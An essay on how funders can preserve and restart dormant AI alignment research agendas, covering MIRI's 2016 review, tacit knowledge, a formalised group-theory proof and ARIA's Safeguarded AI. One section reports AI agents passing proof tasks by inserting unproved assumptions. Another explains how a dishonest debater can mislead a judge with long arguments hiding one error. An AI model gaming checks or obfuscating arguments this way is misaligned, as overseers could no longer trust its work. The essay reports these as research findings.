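MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute if it funded them.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It had particular trouble finding anyone qualified to read the paper on theorem provers, which got only one outside review. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. At the end,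 Dewey, two colleagues and the advisers discussed their impressions for a day.

According to an email from Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, the outside reviewers were to assess the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning. The advisers were to consider how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more work like this would reduce the risk from AI. This division is close to treating competence, progress and importance as separate questions. Open Philanthropy was sensible not to ask outside professors whether the work would help prevent a catastrophe.

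A hundred hours is about 12 working days, roughly what a strategist with twenty agendas could give each one in a year. This was generous by the standards of grantmaking, but Collins had spent years among the physicists before he could talk to them as an equal.

### The findings and the grant

Overall, the reviewers judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get much more done in that time.

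One exception was a paper in which Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how the theorem prover HOL could reason about its own proofs to a limited extent. Gödel's theorems rule this out in full generality. The paper's reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work, although the researchers had not yet tried the method on a realistic case.

The advisers mostly did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial to reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable if done well.

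Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they could have argued for any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million.

Many of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail before almost anyone else, it might draw more technical people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own assessment, and made the grant partly because, if it had underrated the work, other funders were unlikely to provide the missing funding.

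### What the reviewers could see

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reproduces his forecasts:

| Result | Subject | Soares's chance that an outside reviewer would call it good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | Probabilities that respect logical relations between statements | 20% | Two unexcited reviewers |
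| Asymptotic convergence | Learning patterns when answers arrive after long delays | 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and another thought it added very little |
| Optimal predictors (a draft) | Estimating answers that are too expensive to compute | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Proof-producing reflection | A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Praised as technically impressive |
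| Logical induction | Combining the first two | No forecast | No outside review |

MIRI had warned that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the bad reviews were only weak evidence against progress. Suppose reviewers like a paper 20 per cent of the time when it contains real progress and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A funder who initially thinks progress is 50 per cent likely should lower that estimate only to about 46 per cent after one unfavourable review. Five independent unfavourable reviews would lower it to about 30 per cent, but reviewers who all lack the same background are not independent.

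One objection is that an organisation could use this argument to excuse any bad review. A critic wrote in autumn 2016 that it made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group, and struggled to imagine a fairer hearing than the one MIRI had received. But Soares had also named outcomes that would surprise him. He did not expect reviewers to find serious technical flaws, and one of them did, in the main proof of the asymptotic convergence paper. MIRI conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and published clarifications to fill the gaps. Soares was too pessimistic about the theorem-prover paper. He correctly predicted the overall tone, however, and MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and that most of the criticisms were reasonable.

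The way Open Philanthropy divided up the work probably hid some of its value. Soares had counted inductive coherence and asymptotic convergence as one result. The first method made probabilities obey logic, so that the chances of two incompatible claims never added up to more than 1. The second learned from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither was compelling alone, but he was interested in the discovery that the simple ways of doing each were incompatible. That discovery led to logical induction. A reviewer assessing only one of the papers could hardly have seen this.

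Open Philanthropy also decided not to review another result that MIRI had submitted, a solution to a problem in game theory, because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. Soares had thought it the most likely of the results to impress outsiders, and had put the chance at over 40 per cent.

Logical induction was still unpublished, and MIRI asked for confidentiality while Open Philanthropy was hiring its outside reviewers. Only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of the result and reviewed it. Open Philanthropy knew MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work, and reserved judgement until someone had written it up. That was fair, but it meant the overall verdict on MIRI's output was based mainly on preliminary steps.

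Even the long conversations did not reliably get MIRI's ideas across. When Dewey wrote down his understanding halfway through, Soares found that many ideas he thought he had explained had come across as quite different ones. Soares blamed himself for not asking Dewey to explain the ideas back to him sooner. He also regretted letting the discussion focus on which specific failures each piece of research would prevent, since MIRI did not choose its problems that way. In a review of the asymptotic convergence paper, one adviser openly speculated about why MIRI cared about the subject. Soares found the first suggestion plausible but not one of his main concerns, and said that a later one missed the core of his reasons.

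More immersion should fix this kind of misunderstanding, and a funder can test for it with little effort. Before judging an agenda, a grantmaker can write a page on why its researchers think it matters and ask them to correct the page. By 2017 Dewey could explain the researchers' reasons fairly well. Soares called Dewey's new account of the case for the research a decent summary and suggested some changes of wording and emphasis.

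But the main disagreement was hard to see from the papers. Soares traced it to two questions: how hard it is to align a very capable AI system without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrives first. Understanding logical induction perfectly would not answer either question. One adviser wanted research more like double Q-learning, which corrects a common training method's tendency to make AI systems too optimistic about the results of their actions. Soares did not object to such work but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

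All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a rival approach based on current machine learning. They were therefore well qualified to explain the alternatives to agent foundations, but they were not neutral in comparing the two approaches, because they had already chosen one for their own work.

Christiano had thought about related topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research. He had co-written a 2015 paper with two MIRI researchers on reflective oracles, a tool for modelling agents that reason about each other. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might be more optimistic because he understood the alignment problem more deeply. If so, the panel's average was too pessimistic, because it included the views of people who understood the problem less. However, people who find a line of research promising are also more likely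 to stay with it, so long engagement and optimism could go together even if the research is no good. With only four advisers, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Christiano's optimism also had limits. Another reviewer doubted that MIRI's problem with self-trusting theorem provers was a real obstacle, and cited Christiano's view in support.

### The 2017 renewal

Dewey published his own view in 2017. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that MIRI's work on the principles of reasoning and decision-making, if it matured, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. He would have said 20 per cent if there were little other alignment research, but he thought training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising. He had found no case where a complete mathematical theory of this kind helped anyone design or repair a real AI system.

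Even after his study, Dewey relied heavily on other people's judgement. The advisers' low opinion of the work was probably his biggest single piece of evidence that AI researchers saw little in it, and his case for the alternative drew heavily on Christiano's writing. But he thought an estimate of 1 per cent would be too low, because MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record. He concluded that the work deserved enough money to continue at about its current size, but was ambivalent about helping it grow.

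Dewey also knew that a profession's low interest in a piece of work could be misleading. Most philosophers showed little interest in MIRI's work on decision theory, but he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely told him so. He did not discount low interest in the rest of MIRI's research, partly because no comparable group of machine-learning researchers had vouched for it.

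In 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. This was two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant, and more in total than the $3 million it had declined to give in 2016. It attributed the change largely to one machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine-learning community in general. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, since it had by then made several other grants in the field.

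One can defend this as a sound use of borrowed expertise. The 2016 review had not settled the technical quality of MIRI's best result, and a qualified reader had now assessed it. If most reviewers fail to appreciate such work even when it is good, a favourable review is much more informative than an unfavourable one. On the invented figures used earlier, a favourable review would raise a funder's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. Open Philanthropy's conclusion was also modest. It remained sceptical of the research on balance and claimed only a stronger case that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable. That could be enough to justify a grant from a funder willing to back long shots.

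One argument that Open Philanthropy relied on reputation is that two of the reviewer's three qualifications are other people's opinions of the reviewer, and the third is an interest. Open Philanthropy published neither the reviewer's name nor the reasons behind the praise, so readers had only the reviewer's standing to go on. An adviser had vouched for the reviewer, but Open Philanthropy still had to decide which adviser to trust. A reputation in machine learning is good evidence that someone can recognise strong technical work, but weaker evidence that they can tell whether a theory of mathematical uncertainty will help align AI.

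The number of people Open Philanthropy had asked also matters. If nine other similar researchers had read the result and been unimpressed, the same invented figures would leave the funder at about 46 per cent after all ten reviews, slightly below where it started. The grant announcement did not give the number of people asked.

The renewal was a reasonable bet. The review that prompted it was good evidence about MIRI's competence, which in 2016 was the weakest point in its case that an outside expert could address, but it did much less to answer the advisers' doubts about relevance. Open Philanthropy could have strengthened the process by showing the reviewer's arguments to the sceptical advisers and publishing their responses. It may have shown them the arguments privately.

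### What became of the programme

MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing to work on agent foundations. The new work used software and experiments, and sought an alternative to the training methods behind modern AI. By default, MIRI would no longer publish its research. In 2018 Soares mentioned that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how an AI system could trust its successors. He was also spending little time writing papers. A funder repeating the 2016 review would have had less research to send to outsiders.

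Open Philanthropy nevertheless continued to fund MIRI. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported $4.38 million from it that year, more than the whole three-year renewal. In the same post, Soares could not say whether the 2017 push had failed because MIRI executed it badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. His assessment did not cover agent foundations research, which had continued alongside the push. MIRI's public results for 2020 included Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had also developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

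For the next two years MIRI supported the agent foundations team on a small scale and did not try to expand it. MIRI (2024) then put policy and public communication ahead of research in a strategy update. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public had been more receptive to warnings than they had hoped. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks to support regulation.

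When the team left that June, MIRI (2024) praised its work and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. This puzzled a reader of MIRI's newsletter, because research like this was an obvious way to use the extra time that halting AI development would provide.

At the end of 2024, MIRI still supported some alignment research (MIRI, 2024), but a year later it wrote that technical research had been its main focus only until about 2022 (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which together with other donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz, the largest backer of the 2016 grant, was still supporting MIRI ten years later, after MIRI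 had stopped doing most of the research that the reviewers assessed.

Research on agent foundations continues, mostly outside MIRI. In August 2024 Abram Demski wrote that he was taking a break from worrying about money and getting back to research. Arb Research still listed agent foundations as active in 2025, and work on infra-Bayesianism continues within the very small learning-theoretic agenda.

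Other mathematical work on alignment has much better tools. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a researcher at Resolution directed AI agents to turn a major theorem related to learning theory into proofs that a computer can check. The agents took about a week and used an estimated $135,000 of computing. The same tools could also help a funder assess work in agent foundations. Computer checking would have exposed the gaps that a reviewer found in MIRI's proof in 2016, but Open Philanthropy would still have had to judge whether the theorem mattered.

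The later record favours MIRI on technical quality. The papers that bored the reviewers led to a result that a respected outsider admired, and people outside MIRI's circle of reviewers have since built on it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which extends the market idea to claims that nobody can ever settle, calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of its literature. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee describes the agent foundations team as "a slam dunk at the time" and its ideas as foundational to wider discussions of agency, though this opinion deserves less weight because it comes from one employee during a fundraiser.

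The evidence so far favors the advisers' view of the agenda's relevance. They expected it to be little use if deep learning produced transformative AI quickly, and MIRI's leaders eventually gave up on it largely because AI was advancing too quickly. MIRI's attempt to find a different foundation for AI also failed, which counts against Soares's hope that basic research could change what kind of AI comes first.

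But MIRI's leaders never agreed with Dewey that other approaches would work. They gave up on their own research while remaining at least as pessimistic about everyone else's. Open Philanthropy's advisers will have been right to treat logical induction as a sideline if training AI systems on human judgement is enough. If that training fails because nobody understands how the systems reason, Soares will have been right about the problem, even if his programme was too slow to solve it.

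## Can people who never practised an agenda preserve it?

A funder who wants an agenda as insurance has to keep it available after most of its researchers have left, perhaps for decades. The strategists and grantmakers who learned to talk about it while it was active may not be able to preserve it, though relying on them would be the cheapest plan. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise is "parasitical", because someone who speaks a practice language without practising will lose or distort it unless they keep hearing it from people who do the work.

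### How fluency fades

Suppose a strategist has spent three years among agent foundations researchers and can discuss their problems well. She still makes small mistakes, such as thinking that a theorem covers a case it doesn't, and the researchers correct her. When the group breaks up, the corrections stop. She still has the papers and her notes, but she talks about the agenda mainly with other strategists, who know no more than she does. A new colleague who learns the agenda from her will also learn her mistakes, with nobody to correct them. If Collins and Evans are right, fluent outsiders can preserve an agenda for a while, but they need regular contact with the researchers they would be replacing.

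Collins and Evans admit that the idea still needs testing. Goddiksen disputes it, but they find the challenge unconvincing. If Goddiksen is right that people can learn the basics of a field's language by reading, the strategist could refresh her grasp of that language by rereading the papers.

Collins's second imitation game is weak evidence that interactional expertise fades. He still scored close to the physicists after years of attending few meetings, and his clearest mistake as a marker was to apply a view that had become outdated as the field moved on. An outsider's knowledge of a dormant agenda wouldn't become outdated in this way, so it might last longer than Collins's knowledge of gravitational waves.

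A funder could test this fairly cheaply. Before the last researchers leave, it could put the same technical questions to them and to several fluent outsiders, then ask the outsiders again five years later. Former researchers could mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them or when. If the outsiders' later answers were much worse, the funder would know not to rely on them.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

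Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* names the three kinds of tacit knowledge that Reyes-Galindo and Duarte distinguish. The three kinds differ in how easily a funder could store them.

People could write down relational tacit knowledge, but they may be keeping it secret or find it easier to show than to describe. Often they don't realise that the reader lacks it, or that they know it themselves. A good interviewer can recover a lot of this knowledge by asking why nobody tried the obvious approach. Interactional expertise helps a lot here, because the interviewer has to know which approach would have been obvious. But the interviewer has to reach the researchers while they still remember.

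Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Physicists can write down the mechanics of balancing a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride from the equations. Alignment research involves little bodily skill, though an experienced interpretability researcher may recognise a false pattern much as a cyclist corrects a wobble. A team could preserve some of this ability by leaving newcomers a few hundred real and false patterns to practise on, with the answers.

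Riding a bicycle in traffic also requires collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community and changes with it. Cyclists have to know what drivers in their city expect, and they learn this by riding among them. Researchers can record which problems they think are worth a year's work today, but the record will become outdated even if nobody is working on the agenda, because the importance of an alignment problem depends partly on what kinds of AI systems other people are building.

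### What would survive of AI debate

If everyone researching AI debate stopped tomorrow, the founding paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, would still contain the rules and the main theoretical result. In an idealised model, a judge who can only check short arguments can use a debate to settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer would take. A mathematician could learn this from the paper 50 years from now.

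The reason researchers lost confidence in the simplest version of debate would also survive, because Beth Barnes and Christiano published it in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). People had held practice debates about physics puzzles, and the researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. They struggled to stop dishonest debaters from using long arguments with a hidden mistake. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake. If the judge has time to check only one step, the chance of finding the mistake is 1 in 100, so the judge could hardly tell the argument from a sound one of the same length.

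Barnes and Christiano described the failure precisely enough for others to work on it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate designed to avoid it. If the researchers had moved on to other work without reporting the failure, a successor might have spent a year rediscovering it.

Other parts of the agenda would be harder to recover:

| Part of the agenda | Where a successor would find it | What else they would need |
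|---|---|---|
| Rules and proofs | Papers | Mathematical training |
| Software for training debaters | Code repositories | A list of the settings that failed |
| The reason for dropping the simplest version | The 2020 write-up | Former researchers' views on whether the problem is fatal |
| Skill at setting fair questions and noticing evasive answers | Mostly the people who ran debates | Recorded debates with commentary, or practice with an experienced researcher |
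| A sense of which problems are worth trying next | Conversations among researchers | Recent interviews, or a group still at work |

People who never practised debate could look after the papers and code and conduct the interviews. But they couldn't supply the experience of running debates, and their views on what to try next would be poor substitutes for the researchers'.

### Nuclear weapons design

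In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could forget how to build nuclear weapons, even though the basic physics is in any university library. They studied the history of the weapons programmes and interviewed people who had worked in them.

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its physicists understood the principle of the bomb well and expected designing one to be fairly simple. The work took thousands of people more than two years, partly because they had to learn how to shape explosives and work with plutonium. Later bomb programmes were also slow. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and still needed four years, from 1945 to 1949, compared with about three for the United States. Britain had scientists who had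 worked at Los Alamos, but its first test came more than five years after it decided to build a bomb in 1947.

Designers also described a kind of judgement that their computer programs could not give them. The programs only approximated what happens inside an explosion, and designers learned from nuclear tests how far to trust them. Younger designers learned this judgement by working with older ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the skill would be lost when the last designers died. A country that wanted the bomb back would then have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it. They qualified this claim, since people would still know the physics and that a bomb was possible.

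One objection is that the national timelines mostly measure how long it takes a new nuclear power to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years however good its designers are. The designers were not neutral witnesses either, since the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and a designer who wanted to resume had reason to say that tests were irreplaceable. Also, in the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from published information, and they produced a credible design, though nobody built it.

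The study is good evidence that weapons designers knew things their documents did not contain. It is weaker evidence about how quickly such knowledge disappears, because the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed still had it or had only recently retired. An interpretability researcher's sense of when to trust a tool is probably similar to a weapons designer's sense of when to trust a computer program, and may be as hard to pass on without experiments. A theorist in agent foundations can check a proof on paper, without experiments, so if written records are enough to preserve any kind of research, they should be enough for this kind of mathematics.

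### A 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme test of this. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Any two combine to give another in the collection, and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the indivisible pieces from which all finite groups are built, and the classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker describe the work as a project spanning generations, in which trust and consensus were important.

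The people who understood the proof had tried to preserve it themselves. According to Scientific American, Michael Aschbacher, Richard Lyons, Stephen Smith and Ronald Solomon published a 350-page overview. Solomon also belonged to a group rewriting the whole proof, a "Herculean task" according to *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015).

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete, computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to write about 43 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, eight of them as mathematical contributors, but don't describe anyone's background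 in group theory. The plan they gave the agents drew on 139 source works, and the finished project drew on 715 papers and books, so the agents probably had to find much of the literature as they went.

However, they started with about 1.2 million lines from a team led from Tsinghua University, which had spent roughly seven months formalising earlier parts of the proof. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains what that team had to recover from the literature. Proofs relied on earlier results without mentioning them. Two sources might use one name for different objects, or define the same object in different ways and switch between the definitions without warning. Some published statements were wrong. Authors had also left out conditions that they expected readers to know, which is a very ordinary kind of relational tacit knowledge. The agents could recover much of this knowledge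 because a proof with a missing condition fails when a computer checks it.

Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, as well as many misprints and other small errors. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), describes two. In one, a lemma in a book equated two quantities, but the agents found a group for which they differed. They could repair the lemma by replacing the equation with an inequality, but later steps relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

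The other problem was more serious. In 1986 John Walter published a proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which mathematicians use to identify a group from parts of its internal structure. Walter assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always led to another member of the family. The agents started from the group PSL₂(49) and arrived at PSL₂(7), which Walter had excluded. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

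Axiom then consulted Lyons and Solomon. A theory Solomon published in 1976 supplied the key idea for another route, and the agents used it to prove a new result that closed the gap. After the project finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that used methods from the original proof and didn't need the new result.

A team that had not built the classification therefore recovered nearly all of it from written sources. For the worst gap, the team asked Lyons and Solomon, who had spent decades on the subject. It might have managed without them, since the idea was in print and a shorter route existed. But they could point to the relevant theory among hundreds of papers, so the team did not have to find out how long its own search would have taken.

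Even a perfect proof leaves out much of what a research agenda needs. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that it is the conclusion they wanted. 机器之心 reports that early in the project, some agents finished their tasks by adding unproved assumptions. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that relied on them. In a small trial by Nie and colleagues, AI translated ten pieces of mathematics into Lean, and only six translations were correct before review.

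Everyone already agreed on what the classification theorem should say, but agent foundations researchers are still looking for the right definitions of an agent and of trust between an AI system and its successor. A computer could preserve every proof they have written without preserving their reasons for thinking a definition was promising.

Abandoned approaches are also missing from the published record. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the Tsinghua team's system records its failed routes so that it doesn't repeat them. This is an excellent practice for a research group, but it can't recover the routes that mathematicians tried in the 1970s and never mentioned in print.

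The classification also suits AI unusually well. A commenter in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, predicted that AI might soon handle the proof because its arguments are long but need little advanced machinery. The commenter thought the length made it hopeless for people to attempt. AI may make written mathematics much easier to preserve, including the theorems of a dormant alignment agenda. But preserving an agenda is harder for AI when the people who left never agreed on what they were trying to prove.

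### Surveys, problem lists and small grants

Funders and strategists already preserve agendas in several ways, sometimes without intending to. One is the annual *Shallow review*. An entry typically gives a short summary, the reasons the work might help, some researchers' names, recent papers, known criticisms and a guess at how many people are involved. In 2040, a funder could use it to learn that an agenda had existed, find the main papers and see whom to contact.

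A quick survey of public sources can't record much tacit knowledge. The review's "Graveyard" is useful because it shows that work has stopped, but a successor would learn more from the people who stopped. A strategist could ask them what they tried and never published, what they would try next, and what would persuade them to come back. If each interview took a day to prepare, conduct and edit, one strategist could interview a researcher from each of the roughly 70 agendas in about 14 working weeks. This would be a very good use of a generalist's interactional expertise.

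Lists of open problems preserve part of a group's collective knowledge, because they show which questions its members thought worth asking. In December 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with estimates of their difficulty. Such a list is most useful while its author can still update it. A reader who finds it ten years later can't tell which problems have been solved, which turned out to be boring and which nobody has tried. The theoretical problems of agent foundations should go out of date more slowly, but even there a dated note on each failed attempt would help a successor more than another ten problems.

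Small grants to people still doing the research can preserve all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Paying three researchers $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, or about 0.03 per cent of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. That could keep an agenda about as well staffed as the learning-theoretic agenda is now. The researchers would continue to notice each other's mistakes, and fluent outsiders could still talk to them.

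One researcher working alone is a much weaker safeguard. He or she can remember why the group dropped an approach, but has nobody to argue with and may leave for a better-paid job. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is also a reason for a funder to pay for at least one student, since an ageing group's knowledge will disappear if nobody learns it. If no researcher wants to stay full time, a funder could pay a former one to spend a month a year supervising the student and answering questions.

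Problems in very small groups can be hard to see from outside. Three people who talk mostly to each other may develop private terms and habits that nobody else finds useful, and they have a reason to tell the funder that the agenda is still promising. Occasional visits from a critic who knows the subject would help with both problems. The grantmaker organising all this doesn't need to be able to do the research, but someone has to notice that the group is shrinking before its last members accept other jobs.

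### Safeguarded AI after its founder

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, recently changed the direction and leadership of a large programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme as a £59 million effort to use mathematical models and proofs to make AI safe to rely on. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), had spent five years developing the vision behind it.

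The original plan depended on what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for part of an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and set a maximum acceptable probability of a blackout. The AI system must supply a proof that its controller stays within that limit according to the model. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and operators use the controller only if the proof passes. The programme had separate areas for building the mathematical tools, training AI systems to use them, and trying the results in real industries. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade governments to let powerful AI operate only behind such gatekeepers.

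In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the area for training AI systems, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told his colleague Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select none of the applicants. The technology officer asked whether they could stop the process at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

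This was a forecast about what AI companies would do, and did not refute the research that ARIA had planned to fund. ARIA had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for that research. If the forecast proves wrong, the proposals will be a good record of what the teams intended, but the people who could explain them will have moved on to other work. ARIA could improve the record with little effort by asking each team which parts of its plan it had doubted.

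By April 2026 Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and that ARIA designs its programmes "to outlive their founders".

Several things made the handover easier. ARIA credits Ammann with deep technical knowledge of the programme and existing relationships with its researchers, and says she had in effect been running it alongside Dalrymple. He stayed on as a technical adviser, so she could still ask him why he had made a particular choice. The researchers building the mathematical tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives, and the original programme document remained public. Because all of these were in place, nobody can tell how the programme would have done with the documents alone.

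How much of Dalrymple's vision survived depends on which part one considers essential. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme document from May 2026, Ammann keeps the mathematical models, the formal statements of what counts as safe, and the proofs, but moves the £18 million into the tools and concentrates first on cybersecurity. Ammann also gives up on timely international agreement to require gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient. The mathematical approach is therefore preserved, but someone who valued the programme as a route to international control of AI might say that its main purpose had gone. Because the document states the changes and the reasons for them, a future director can at least see what to reconsider.

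Ammann was not an outsider to the programme, so the handover is not good evidence that outsiders can preserve an agenda. Someone who spends years defining research problems, choosing teams and changing their direction is doing part of a programme's work, even if other people write the proofs. Collins and Evans had trouble classifying managers like her, and don't think the label matters much. The years of overlap matter more to a funder, because a director who arrived after Dalrymple and his colleagues had left could have read the same documents but would have had nobody to ask about them.

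Some of the programme's new tools could make later handovers easier. Ammann wants the system to store dead ends along with successful proofs, so that people can trace how a result was reached. She also wants software that helps people put tacit knowledge into words. If this works, a successor could see which proofs researchers attempted and where they failed, but not which ideas they dismissed in conversation without trying.

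The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann lists looking after its open-source tools beyond that date as an unsolved problem. The tools will need maintenance, documentation and a community of contributors. ARIA could pay someone to maintain the software for years, but the contributors will probably stop contributing unless they have a use for it in their own work.

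## Can people who never practised an agenda restart it?

Suppose that by 2035 nobody has worked on AI debate for eight years, and a funder wants to restart the research. The papers and code survive, along with a few interviews with the people who stopped. Somebody has to notice that conditions have changed, choose which problems to reopen, find people to work on them, help those people recover the skill, and judge whether they are making progress. A strategist who has talked about debate but never worked on it could do some of this well, but would need practitioners, or a good substitute for them, for the rest.

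### What a restart involves

A strategist who knows why work stopped can watch for the obstacle to disappear. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when AI models argue against each other, their accuracy collapses after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. If researchers had given up on debate for this reason, the strategist could test each new model and contact the former researchers when one stayed accurate for twenty turns. The strategist could do this without having practised the research, but would need a record of the specific obstacle, because a note that the team had lost hope wouldn't show what to test.

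Choosing which problems to reopen is harder. An outsider could rule out problems that others have since solved and those that mattered only for kinds of AI nobody builds any more. Choosing among the rest requires judging which problems can now be solved. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, suggested in its launch announcement that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn such judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. An outsider could rely on a former researcher's judgement, or fund work on several problems at once and see which ones progress.

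Of the tasks involved in restarting an agenda, finding people suits a fluent outsider best. A grantmaker who has talked to researchers for years knows who used to work on the agenda and who left unwillingly, and can explain the agenda to a logician or an economist well enough to interest them. But the grantmaker can't teach newcomers the work, only pay for visits and apprenticeships where they might learn it.

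Early progress is hard to recognise because much of it looks like failure. In the early debate experiments, an outsider would have seen a dishonest debater win after each round of rule changes. The researchers had to judge that obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a hidden mistake, were a deeper problem than the tricks they had already dealt with. An outsider might have cut the funding too early or paid for another year of rule changes.

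### Laboratories that copied a laser

The best-known evidence on recovering a skill comes from Collins's first research project. In 1970 he wandered around the laboratories at the University of Essex looking for a master's thesis topic. He wrote about a group that was trying to copy a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021).

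A gas laser can produce more power at higher pressure, but the electric current that energises the gas then tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by firing very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. It had a working laser in early 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in 1970, when nobody else had got beyond about half of atmospheric pressure. The device, which became known as the TEA laser, was not especially complicated. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put the cost of the equipment at between £500 and £2,000, and thought that anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

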